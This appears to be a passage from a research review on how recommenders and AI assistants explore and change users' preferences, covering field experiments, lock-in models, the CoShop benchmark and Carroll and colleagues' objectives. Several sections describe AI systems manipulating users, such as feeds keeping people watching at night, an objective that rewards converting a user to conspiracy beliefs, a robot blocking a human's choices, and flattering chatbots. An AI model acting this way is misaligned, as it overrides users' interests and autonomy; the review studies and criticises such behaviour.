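This is good evidence that the recommender learned from the campaign, but it isn't conclusive. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than the shares of games, anime and astrology, which is odd if the system had discovered a neglected taste for celebrities. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so simply staying up later could change the mix of videos people see, perhaps towards games and away from farming. Luo and colleagues add that the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, the group they expected the system to learn most about, but the differences between groups are small enough to be chance.

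Whatever the mechanism, one unfamiliar clip led people to watch more, which defeated the campaign's purpose. An agent that explores on a user's behalf needs some standard for judging the results, and if that standard is viewing time, it will learn how to keep the user watching late into the night. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to find users' neglected interests, but warn that the same method makes an app harder to stop using.

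The experiment doesn't show whether users were glad of the extra videos. Someone who watches at 3 a.m. and wishes the next morning that she had slept has the kind of conflicting preferences that Beshears and colleagues describe, but her viewing record doesn't include the regret. The experiment also doesn't show whether users' own tastes changed. The recommender kept running for all eight weeks, so the lasting effect may have come entirely from what it showed them.

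After the Spotify experiment, by contrast, the effects on plays and variety soon shrank and in some cases disappeared, according to Holtz and colleagues, who followed users until mid-July. During the experiment, the personalised shelf had also affected listening from parts of the app that Spotify hadn't changed, such as search and the user's own library. Plays from those parts rose by about 10%, and their variety among listeners fell by 3.3%, which suggests that people had begun to look for different things themselves. These effects also faded after the experiment ended.

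One possible reason is that Spotify chose the shelf's contents in advance and didn't update them, so the shelf couldn't build on users' responses. It also disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed one podcast, so many people who responded to it saw it only briefly. The follow-up isn't a clean test of lasting change, because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May. After that, the groups may have become more alike partly because the control group was catching up. But the results suggest that a brief set of recommendations has little lasting effect if nothing reinforces it.

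### Feeds and political opinions

Political opinions are closer to what people value than plays or clicks are, and researchers can ask about them directly. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks, and asked about their political opinions before and after. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, according to the University of St.Gallen.

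Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased people's use of X and made their opinions more conservative. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side didn't change significantly. Switching off the algorithmic feed had no effect on the political attitudes of people who had been using it.

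That null result matches an earlier one. According to Bocconi University, a study with Meta during the 2020 US election found no measurable change in attitudes when researchers turned off Facebook's algorithm. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that such studies can't tell whether the algorithm had already had its effect before they began. This makes the Facebook result weaker evidence that feeds don't affect opinions than many people took it to be. The X experiment makes an earlier effect a plausible explanation for the Facebook result, although Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 differ in many other ways.

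Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason why switching off the algorithm doesn't undo its effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off, so their chronological feeds still showed the activists' posts. The experiment therefore can't separate a lasting change in people's values from a lasting change in what they read.

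It's also unclear how deep the change went. Someone may come to oppose an investigation because she has read new claims about it, while still caring about fairness as much as before. The experiment found no significant effect on party identification, which fits that reading. Either way, it shows a feed changing people's opinions, which is a different concern from a feed that keeps their opinions the same.

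### Chatbots and the range of ideas

A chatbot that learns from its users and then advises them could affect a whole population at once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. This differs from an assistant locking in a single user, because everyone might change their minds on the way to the shared view.

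In their mathematical model, a chatbot and a group of people all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, which each person measures with some noise. The chatbot combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People then update on its answer without realising that it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

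Let λ₁ be how much weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief and λ₂ how much weight each person gives to the chatbot's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each time old evidence travels from the people to the chatbot and back, its weight is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if the product of the number of people and the two weights is at most 1, and is certain to miss it if the product is larger. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the influence of early measurements fades and everyone converges on the truth. If both weights are 0.2, the product is 4. The weight of the early measurements then quadruples on every round trip, while new measurements come in at a steady rate and soon hardly count.

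With millions of users, even a little trust would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to the views of a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from sources other than its users. It applies only loosely to tastes because it is about facts, and jazz has no single true value that all listeners are trying to estimate.

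Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in words. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions bunched near one extreme. This shows little about whether or how fast real opinions would converge, because the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and language models may revise their statements more readily than people do.

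The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree and counted a set of messages as less diverse if its concepts were close together on the same branches.

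On this measure, diversity fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers put more weight on the website's switches to newer versions of a model. At all three switches they could study, the trend in diversity turned downwards, though other measures of diversity didn't always show the same result. They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change wasn't just due to different people using the website. All six versions of this analysis pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

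These results are hints at best. The website switched everyone to the new version at once, so there is no comparison group, and the new version may be good at different tasks and so attract different questions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity drops, and call for randomised trials. The topics people raise with a chatbot also aren't the same as their opinions. Someone who asks about abortion every day for a month may be growing more or less certain of her view.

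### What people value once the system is gone

The table sorts the field evidence by the three outcomes.

| Study | What people saw | What they chose | What they valued without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised or popular podcasts | More plays, less variety per listener | Not measured, but the effect on plays faded |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Recommendations or none | Sales concentrated on fewer types of product | Not measured |
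| Luo and colleagues | More games and anime, less about books | More viewing, above all late at night | Not measured, and the recommender kept running |
| Gauthier and colleagues | More conservative posts, fewer from traditional media | More use of X, more conservative activists followed | Opinions, but with the feed or its after-effects still present |
| Qiu and colleagues | Not measured | Less diverse concepts after version changes | Not measured |

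Experiments have firmly established that recommendations change what people choose, sometimes after a very small intervention. Whether they narrow each person's choices depends on the recommender, what it is compared with and how narrowing is measured. The effects can last for weeks, but in the clearest cases something continued to sustain them, such as a retrained recommender or a longer list of followed accounts.

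None of these studies shows that an agent stopped anyone's taste from changing. Showing this would require a *no-agent baseline*, meaning how the person's preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. Among the studies of shopping, listening and viewing, only Lee and Hosanagar's had a group without recommendations, and that experiment lasted two weeks. If a listener would have taken a year to come to like jazz on her own, a two-week experiment couldn't detect that a recommender had prevented it.

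The third column of outcomes is nearly empty, though researchers could fill it with fairly ordinary methods. They could randomly assign listeners to a service that copies their past choices, one that explores, or a plain catalogue. After six months, they would take all three away, ask everyone to rate the same unfamiliar tracks with the genre and artist hidden, and offer them a free ticket to a concert of their choice. They would also ask whether people were happy with how their taste had developed. The main obstacle is probably that a company would have to give some customers a worse product for months. But Holtz and colleagues mention that Spotify already keeps some groups of users out of its home-page experiments for long periods, so companies do sometimes accept this.

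## How an assistant can help a user explore

When an assistant plays jazz for a listener who has never asked for it, the assistant may learn about her, she may learn about herself, or the service may learn something that helps other listeners. People call all three exploration, but they differ in who bears the burden and who benefits.

Suppose a user heard a lot of jazz as a child and knows she dislikes it, but the assistant has no record of this and finds out only by playing her an evening of jazz. She has a dull evening, learns nothing herself, and benefits only if later recommendations improve. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers commonly see exploration in recommenders this way, as a means of reducing the system's uncertainty. In this case the assistant could learn the same thing more easily by asking her.

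If a user has never heard jazz, the assistant can't find out whether she likes it by asking, because she doesn't know. She has to try it, and she both sits through the dull sessions and gets the benefit of trying. With a new album that nobody has played, the first listener risks a dull evening, while most of the benefit goes to people who come later.

### Experiments for the benefit of other users

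Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) mention in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* that the navigation app Waze sometimes recommends a road because it has no information about that road. The driver's phone reports the traffic, and later drivers get better directions. A driver who cares only about her own trip would rather let someone else try the road, so the app has to give her a reason to go. Economists call this problem *incentivised exploration*.

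In the model of Kremer and colleagues, users arrive one at a time, and each makes a single choice. They don't see what happened to earlier users, but the platform does. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, show with an example how the platform can use this advantage. In a music version of the example, there are two new albums, and everyone would enjoy a given album equally. Album A's quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Album B is perfect (1) with probability 0.4 and worthless (0) otherwise.

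The first listener picks A, because its average is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. The service now has A's score. If it publishes that score, the second listener tries B only if the score is below 0.4. In the other 60% of cases, nobody ever tries B.

Now suppose the service keeps A's score secret and recommends B to the second listener whenever A scored below 0.8. She knows the rule but not the score. If the service recommends B, she can infer that A scored below 0.8. A's average quality is then 0.4, the same as B's, so she has no reason to refuse. If A scored above 0.8, the service sends the second listener to A and the third to B. The third listener is also willing to follow a recommendation of B, because there is a 62% chance that the second listener has already found B perfect. After three listeners, the service knows the quality of both albums and can send everyone else to the better one.

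Kremer and colleagues prove that with two options of this fixed kind, the number of people who get the worse one stays below a limit, however many people use the platform. They also find that a platform that can pay its users should spend the whole budget on the second user. In the example, a payment worth 0.1 would make the second listener willing to try B whatever A had scored.

When results vary by chance, one trial isn't enough to judge an option, so the platform has to mix many experiments in with its ordinary recommendations. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) shows that people can still do best by following the recommendations, because any one of them is much more likely to be the option that looks best so far than to be an experiment.

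The method breaks down if users have their own sources of information. In another of Chakarov and colleagues' examples, each listener has a 50% chance of seeing all past results, and the service can't tell who has seen them. A listener who knows that A scored 0.7 will refuse to try B. If A scored above 0.4, a service that makes only recommendations everyone would accept never learns about B. Chakarov and colleagues show that more flexible messages can solve the problem in this example, but also construct cases where no message can.

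*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) points out that people may also dislike recommendations that come without reasons, or the thought of being singled out as test subjects. It proposes showing users part of the record instead. The platform splits early users into "focus groups" that see only some of the results, so that a few groups see the favourite do badly by chance and try the alternative.

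All of this assumes that the platform aims to do what is best for its users as a whole. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) acknowledges that the platform would often be a company, but expects its goal to match users' welfare in most cases. The bedtime campaign that kept people watching at night is a reason to doubt that the two match so often.

Incentivised exploration isn't much help to the jazz listener. It works when an option is equally good for everyone, as a fast road roughly is, but other people's experience of jazz can't settle whether she would enjoy it. Withholding information about her own past wouldn't work either, since she remembers it. Kremer and colleagues show that nobody can be persuaded to experiment if the familiar option is certain to be better than the new one is on average. The short-sighted listener in the twenty-evening example is in this position. The assistant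 can honestly change her mind only if it has something new to tell her, such as that people with similar histories often liked jazz.

### Trials at a falling rate

An assistant can also help her learn about herself, even if it never finds out directly how much she enjoyed a session. In their model of a human and a robot who share a bandit problem, Chan and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the option with the best average so far is the one she requests most often. The assistant does two things:

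1. It schedules trials of every option, which never stop but become rarer and rarer.
2. In all other sessions, it plays whatever she has requested most often.

The trials ensure that the user eventually gets an accurate idea of every option. She then mostly asks for the best one, and the share of sessions spent on the others falls towards zero.

For example, the assistant could play jazz in sessions 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on for the listener who gave up on it after one bad session, although she would enjoy it 9 times in 10. If she enjoys jazz in sessions 4 and 9, her average for it rises to 2/3 and she starts requesting it. If session 16 also goes well, jazz is her most frequent request after 17 sessions.

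If jazz pleases her only 3 times in 10, she loses an average of 0.3 points per trial. With trials at the square-numbered sessions, she loses 3 points over the ten trials in the first 100 sessions, and 9.3 points over the 31 trials in the first 1,000, which is less than 0.01 a session. The drawback is that the assistant sometimes plays jazz when she has asked for something else. A real assistant would presumably have to offer the trial instead, and she could turn it down.

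### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

Some people follow a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", repeating a choice that pleased them and switching after one that didn't. A listener who follows it, and who enjoys jazz 90% of the time and her usual genre 60% of the time, will spend a fifth of her sessions on the worse genre, however long she continues. But the assistant can tell from her requests whether she enjoyed each session. If it has just played jazz and she asks for jazz again, she enjoyed it, and if she asks for anything else, she didn't.

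Chan and colleagues prove that an assistant that accounts for this can do as well as the best possible player who sees every reward, at least when each session either succeeds or fails. The assistant treats the user's requests as ratings rather than as instructions. If jazz has pleased her in eight sessions out of nine and she asks for her usual genre instead after the one bad session, the assistant plays jazz again because the overall record favours it.

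An assistant can help a person more when her choices reveal more about what she has experienced, so the best learner isn't always the easiest to help. Across a dozen simulated learners, Chan and colleagues found that the more the first five choices revealed about the best option, the less reward the learner and assistant tended to lose afterwards (a correlation of −0.82). A skip button may be useful for the same reason, because skipping a track reveals something about what the user thinks of it, whereas requesting an old favourite may only reflect habit.

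In the 50-round simulations, a win-stay, lose-shift learner with a suitable assistant scored 3.5 points less than it would have by always choosing the best option. The best learner without an assistant fell short by 3.2 points. The table shows how many more rewards each kind of learner collected with an assistant than alone, for each assumption the assistant made about how the human learned.

| How the human learns | Correct assumption | Assistant expects a mostly greedy learner | Assistant expects a near-perfect planner |
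|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy: picks the best average so far, with a few random choices | +2.1 | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best | +0.6 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | +2.4 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Near-perfect planner | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.7 |

An assistant trained for a mostly greedy learner helped all four of the imperfect learners, while one trained for a near-perfect planner made three of them worse off. The near-perfect planner did better alone, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the assistant. If a designer doesn't know how users learn, it seems safer to assume they learn in a simple way, though real people may not resemble any of these programs.

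In a variant of the game, the assistant moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the human pick. The trained assistants developed a three-phase strategy. They first played the options about equally often, so that the human could form an opinion of each. They then let her choose and watched what she picked, and for the remaining rounds they played what they took to be her favourite. Assistants that assumed she already knew her favourite skipped the first phase. For the listener, the three-phase strategy would mean a few evenings of varied music, then some when she chooses the music, and then a settled playlist.

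### Questions, examples and explanations

A conversation can teach someone about her own tastes faster than trial and error can. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin criticise shopping agents for treating customers as experts who can describe exactly what they want if the agent asks enough questions. Someone who has never heard of lug depth (how deep the tread of a hiking boot is) can't say what depth she prefers. Their model of such users, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature:

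- *Search features*, such as price. The user already knows what she prefers, so a question is enough.
- *Experience features*, such as the shape of a neckline. She knows what she likes when she sees it, so the agent has to show her examples.
- *Credence features*, such as a choice between two similar fabrics. She needs an explanation before she can have a view.

A listener can probably say whether she wants music with vocals. She may have to hear a long improvised solo to know whether she likes it, and she may not care how a soloist varies the tune until someone explains what to listen for.

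To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. People often needed different help with the same feature, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of which features to explain. Both percentages may be too high, because any written answer counted as a preference, and some participants may have answered only because they felt they should.

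They then built a benchmark, CoShop, with 100 simulated customers each for clothes, films and books. Each customer's preferences are based on a target item that a real person bought or rated. At first the customer knows only a few of her preferences, about 4 of 37 for clothes. The agent talks with her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue, and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if she picks the target, so the target has to be among the five and she has to know enough about her own preferences to recognise it.

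When Saracay and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the full list of preferences at the start, it succeeded 94.3% of the time. With CoPref customers, its success rate fell to 27.6%. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, but 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. Stronger models have come out since, so current agents may do better.

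The agents were good at finding products but taught customers little. On average, no model brought out more than 54% of customers' preferences in any category. None explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask customers to confirm something they had already said. For clothes, its five recommendations included the target item 65% of the time, but customers picked the target only 56% of the time.

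When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions of example items with complete ones, customers of the small model GPT-4.1-mini became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the model's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. In all six comparisons, success was lower when agents had access to the customer's past ratings. For films, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell from 46% to 24%, and its customers became aware of a quarter of their preferences instead of two-fifths. Perhaps agents with access to past ratings were less likely to show customers anything new. If so, this is a small example of the lock-in that critics of preference-learning agents worry about.

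CoShop tests preference discovery, not preference change. The target item fixes all of the customer's preferences before the conversation begins, including those the customer isn't yet aware of. Real people may form a preference because of how an agent explains something, and might have formed a different preference if the explanation had been different. This can't happen in CoShop, so an agent that talks people into things would look no worse than one that helps them work out what they want.

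### What happened when platforms added exploration

Companies have tested exploration on very large numbers of real users, although they mostly measure how much people use the service. Chen and colleagues, who worked at Google, tried several methods on a platform with billions of users. One simply made recommendations more varied. Another changed what the recommender learned from:

reward = 4 × usual reward, if the user enjoys an item on a topic new to her

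reward = usual reward, otherwise

A surprising item that she ignores earns nothing extra, so the system learns to look for surprises that people like.

Variety alone didn't significantly improve the platform's measure of users' enjoyment, and adding more variety made it slightly worse. Rewarding welcome surprises improved that measure and brought people back on more days. Over the six-week test, users also engaged with more topics each week than the comparison group, and the gap widened. In a further test, the researchers also marked the welcome surprises in each user's history so that the recommender could build on them. With this change, a larger number of casual users, who had been active on one to four of the previous 14 days, became regular users.

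These are good results for exploration, but a topic counted as new if the user hadn't interacted with it for seven days. Some of the "new" interests were probably old ones that the recommender hadn't been showing. It also isn't clear that casual users benefit from becoming regular ones, though the platform certainly does.

Newer tests use language models to decide what to explore. A recommender that learns only from past behaviour can connect two interests only if users have already moved from one to the other. According to *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), even systems designed for exploration are stuck in the feedback loop between past behaviour and new recommendations. A language model can suggest other connections from its general knowledge.

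Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, tested this on a Google video platform for over 30 days. A small model summarised each user's interests and proposed three related but unfamiliar ones for each. Watch time rose by 0.04%, or about a second and a half a day for someone who watches for an hour. The number of topics people engaged with also rose by 0.04%, and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%. The last figure is the closest measure of whether people acquired new interests, and the effect is tiny. The test also added videos based on the summaries of existing interests, so the unfamiliar suggestions may not account for all of these increases.

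The platform's ranking system seems to have limited exploration. It showed videos from the unfamiliar interests 41% less often than videos from the summarised ones. When it did show them, users were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the unfamiliar interests uncovered topics the usual system misses. But the ranking system showed only the videos it predicted each user would like, so users might have been much less likely to watch the others.

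*NEXT* (2026) reports larger effects from a test on a short-video platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos people saw by 0.51%. This is weak evidence of broader viewing, since people who watch half a percent longer will see about half a percent more videos anyway.

Exploration often hurts a service's results in the short term, so its placement matters. Chen and Hegde (2025), in *Where to Explore*, describe a television streaming platform that places a row of exploratory titles further down the page, where people engage less and a poor suggestion does little harm. Similarly, an assistant might offer the listener jazz while she is cooking rather than when she has sat down to listen. It is less clear how much exploration people want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) points out that most methods assume more exploration is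 better until accuracy drops sharply, and argues that exploration can stop being useful to people well before then.

### What five trials cost

Suppose the listener has 100 sessions ahead of her, and the assistant uses the first five to try jazz. As before, her usual genre is worth 0.6, and there is a 0.3 chance that jazz is worth 0.9 to her and a 0.7 chance that it is worth 0.3. If five trials settle the matter,

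jazz doesn't suit her: 5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −1.5

jazz suits her: 100 × (0.9 − 0.6) = +30

average: 0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 1.5 = +7.95

The average gain is worth about 13 sessions of her usual genre.

If each session either pleases her or doesn't, five sessions can't show for certain whether jazz suits her. The best rule is then to switch to jazz if at least four of the five please her. About 8% of listeners whom jazz suits will wrongly give up on it, and about 3% of the others will wrongly switch. If nobody ever reconsiders, the average gain falls to about 6.6. Using up to ten sessions hardly changes this average, because the extra accuracy roughly offsets the extra dull evenings. With a single session, the average gain is only about 1.7.

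The assistant can run fewer trials by stopping after the second failure, since four successes out of five are then impossible. If jazz doesn't suit a listener, they would sit through about three sessions on average instead of five, and the final decision would be the same.

Holding the trials early is much better. If the assistant holds one only every 20 sessions, she learns the answer only after session 81. Even if five trials settle the matter, the average gain falls from 7.95 to 1.11. But five unfamiliar evenings in a row may annoy her. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that people lose trust in assistants whose suggestions are badly timed or intrusive, and often switch them off. If she switches them off after the second evening, she loses the chance of the 30-point gain.

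The calculation also assumes that her taste is settled. In the earlier example of a growing taste, the first five jazz sessions average 0.5, so an assistant that goes by averages would conclude that she prefers her usual genre, even though the fifth session was already better. If she chose jazz for all 100 sessions, she would end up 27.9 points ahead. Trying jazz less and less often could also fail her, because what she gains from one session may fade before the next.

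## Which of a person's changing preferences an agent should serve

The 27.9-point gain from 100 jazz sessions is based on how much the listener enjoys each session at the time. By her original taste, every session is worse than her usual genre. So even an assistant that could predict exactly how her liking would grow would have to decide which of her tastes to serve. The same problem arises, with far more at stake, when people's values change, for example when they have a child.

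### A model of a person who changes

Most methods for training AI systems to do what people want treat those wants as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- States *s* of the outside world.
- States θ of the person, which include anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods.
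- Actions *a* that the agent can take.
- A transition rule, which gives the probability of each next pair of *s* and θ, given the present pair and the agent's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
- Reward functions R_θ, one for each θ. Each gives the score that a person in state θ would assign to an action and its result.

For the growing taste, θ can be the number of jazz sessions the listener has heard. Her usual genre always scores 0.6, while the score for jazz rises from 0.3 to 0.9 as θ increases.

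In an ordinary decision process, an action in a given situation has one score. Here it can have several, because the listener can use her current taste to judge an evening that comes after her taste has changed. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single plan gets the highest possible total by every R_θ the person could come to have. The jazz case is ambiguous because the best plan by her first taste contains no jazz, while the best plan by her final taste is all jazz. If her liking for jazz stopped growing at 0.5, there would be no ambiguity, because she would prefer her usual genre under every taste she could reach.

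Because θ includes beliefs, the model also counts discovering a preference as a change in the person. Carroll and colleagues mention a solution for that case, which is to score everything as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This works for a listener who already has a settled taste for jazz but doesn't know it. It doesn't help when the taste itself grows, because she could know all the facts at the start and still rate jazz at 0.3.

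### Eight objectives

An agent that plans ahead needs a rule for ranking plans, so its designer has to choose which θ to use when scoring each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. In the table, θ₀ is the person's state at the start, θₜ her state at step t, and θ_H her state at the end. Where the outcome is uncertain, the agent maximises the expected total score. The last column compares 20 sessions of jazz with 20 of the usual genre, assuming the listener would never hear jazz without the assistant.

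| Objective | What the agent maximises | Score for switching to jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R_{θₜ} | +3.9 |
| Final | Σₜ R_{θ_H} | +6 |
| Initial | Σₜ R_{θ₀} | −6 |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ without the agent) × R_θ | −6 |
| Constrained | Σₜ R_{θₜ}, using only plans that leave the development of θ as it would be without the agent | Not allowed |
| Myopic | R_{θₜ} for the present step only | −0.3 in the first session |
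| Privileged | Σₜ R_{θ*}, for one θ* that the designer picks | From −6 to +6 |
| Unambiguously desirable | No total: a plan must do at least as well as inaction by every R_θ, and no other such plan may improve on it by one R_θ without doing worse by another | Not allowed |

The real-time and final objectives favour jazz. The privileged objective favours jazz if the designer picks a taste that rates it above 0.6. The other five leave the listener with her usual genre.

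An agent that scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment may score higher by changing those preferences. This real-time objective seems natural, since the person with those preferences is the one who lives through the moment, and a recommender that learns to collect as many clicks as possible over time roughly follows it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He scores a step without them at 10 and a step with them at −100. But one step of exposure turns him into a believer, who scores further exposure at 100. Over three steps, the real-time objective totals 30 if the agent leaves him alone and 100 if it converts him.

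People often judge better in hindsight, which is the rationale for the final objective. But it gives no weight to any objections they had along the way, and it would favour converting Bob even if there were only one step. In the jazz case, it favours switching if at least four sessions remain, compared with at least eight for the real-time objective. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of finished answers, resembles this objective, and that this may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

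A myopic agent considers only the present step, so it can't plan to change people for the sake of later rewards, but it can still change them by accident. It has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. It also can't help a listener through three disappointing evenings for the sake of sixteen better ones.

The natural-shift objective scores each step by the preferences the person would have had in the no-agent baseline. It is meant to allow for growth without rewarding the agent for causing it, but it gives no credit for any improvement in preferences that only the agent could bring about. It can also score an evening by a taste the person doesn't have. Suppose friends would have won the listener over to jazz by the tenth session, but the assistant filled her evenings so completely that she never heard their records. The objective would then favour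 jazz from the tenth session on, although she still rates it at 0.3.

The constrained objective also uses the baseline, but forbids the agent from causing any departure from the baseline. In the jazz case, this rules out even one session. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the agent is only allowed to do nothing.

Designers who think they know which preferences are right, such as those a person would have with full information and no biases, can use the privileged objective. The agent behaves well if they are right, but the objective doesn't help them find out whether they are.

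Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the unambiguously desirable objective, lets an agent influence people only if none of their possible selves would be worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Allowing some influence matters for tutoring and therapy systems, whose purpose is to change people. But one dissenting self can block a plan, as when the listener's first self objects to jazz.

The test applies to totals, though, so an assistant can pass it even if some sessions score below the listener's usual genre. Suppose the crossover style from the earlier example is available. It scores 0.65 by her first taste, and it scores above her usual genre by that taste and every later one, so the assistant may play it. By her first taste, each crossover session gains 0.05 over her usual genre and each jazz session loses 0.3. The assistant may therefore include two jazz sessions among the twenty,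 because 18 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3, which is still a gain. A third jazz session would make the total negative.

### When an agent serves the first preference

Carroll and colleagues show that serving the preferences a user had before the agent could influence her can produce lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the agent learns his preferences, the best plan for satisfying those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then stops believing by chance, the plan is to convert him again, against his present wishes. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since a believer will say he wants to see more.

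They also describe a cooking game in which a human and a robot fill orders together. The human starts out caring only about serving dishes, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. If she put an onion in a pot, she would begin to like working with onions and would serve less. A robot that served her first preference would therefore have a reason to block her way to the pot, even when using the onion would raise the team's score. A music assistant with this objective would have a similar reason not to mention a friend's jazz concert. If the listener came to like jazz, she would start asking for it, and each session she then enjoyed would count as a loss of 0.3.

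An assistant that maximises the initial objective can also change the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, though his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximises his initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then scores every step at −10. The assistant takes no account of changes in his preferences, but it still causes them, because living as a poet changes what he wants. The natural-shift and myopic objectives give the same bad result here, and so would a privileged objective based on his original ambition.

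A more sophisticated formula may not solve the problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores them at 100 and −100. All four scores match Bob's. Yet nudging Diana seems much easier to defend than converting Bob, and any rule based only on the scores and transitions gives the same answer for both. The jazz case also involves a loss at first and a gain later, though both are smaller. Judging whether it is more like Diana's case or Bob's requires knowing what the change is and how it comes about.

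### Choices that change the chooser

Suppose the listener also asks her assistant to help her think about whether to have a child. She now values her work and her freedom, but as a parent she would probably put the child first, and might be appalled at the thought of having chosen not to have the child.

Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey named after a 2014 book by the philosopher L. A. Paul, sets out why Paul thinks such a choice defeats ordinary rational decision-making:

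1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, weights it by its probability, and picks the option with the highest total.
2. How good an outcome would be depends partly on what it is like to live through, and she can assess this only by imagining it.
3. She can't imagine a kind of experience that she has never had.
4. She therefore can't put a value on an outcome that involves one, and the calculation can't begin.

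The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* calls an experience *epistemically* transformative if it teaches someone what it is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and *personally* transformative if it changes things like her core preferences and life goals. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only epistemically transformative, but becoming a parent is both, on L. A. Paul's view. When an experience is of both kinds, someone deciding whether to have it has to choose whether to go by her present preferences or by later ones that she doesn't yet know.

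A first evening of jazz is like a first taste of Vegemite. If the listener were going to hear only one session, Paul's argument would show at most that she can't know beforehand what it will be like. The twenty sessions are more like another of the encyclopedia's examples, a couple who fall in love. Smiling at someone isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner, but at the start neither of them could have imagined what the relationship would be like decades later. If a taste grows this way, there is no evening when an assistant is obviously about to change her, and so no obvious moment for it to ask whether she minds.

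Many philosophers reject Paul's second or third step. Villiger reports a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Others argue that people can learn from testimony or from similar experiences. For example, a listener who knows blues can make a fair guess about jazz. These replies seem convincing for music, especially because the assistant can tell her whether thousands of listeners with similar histories came to like jazz.

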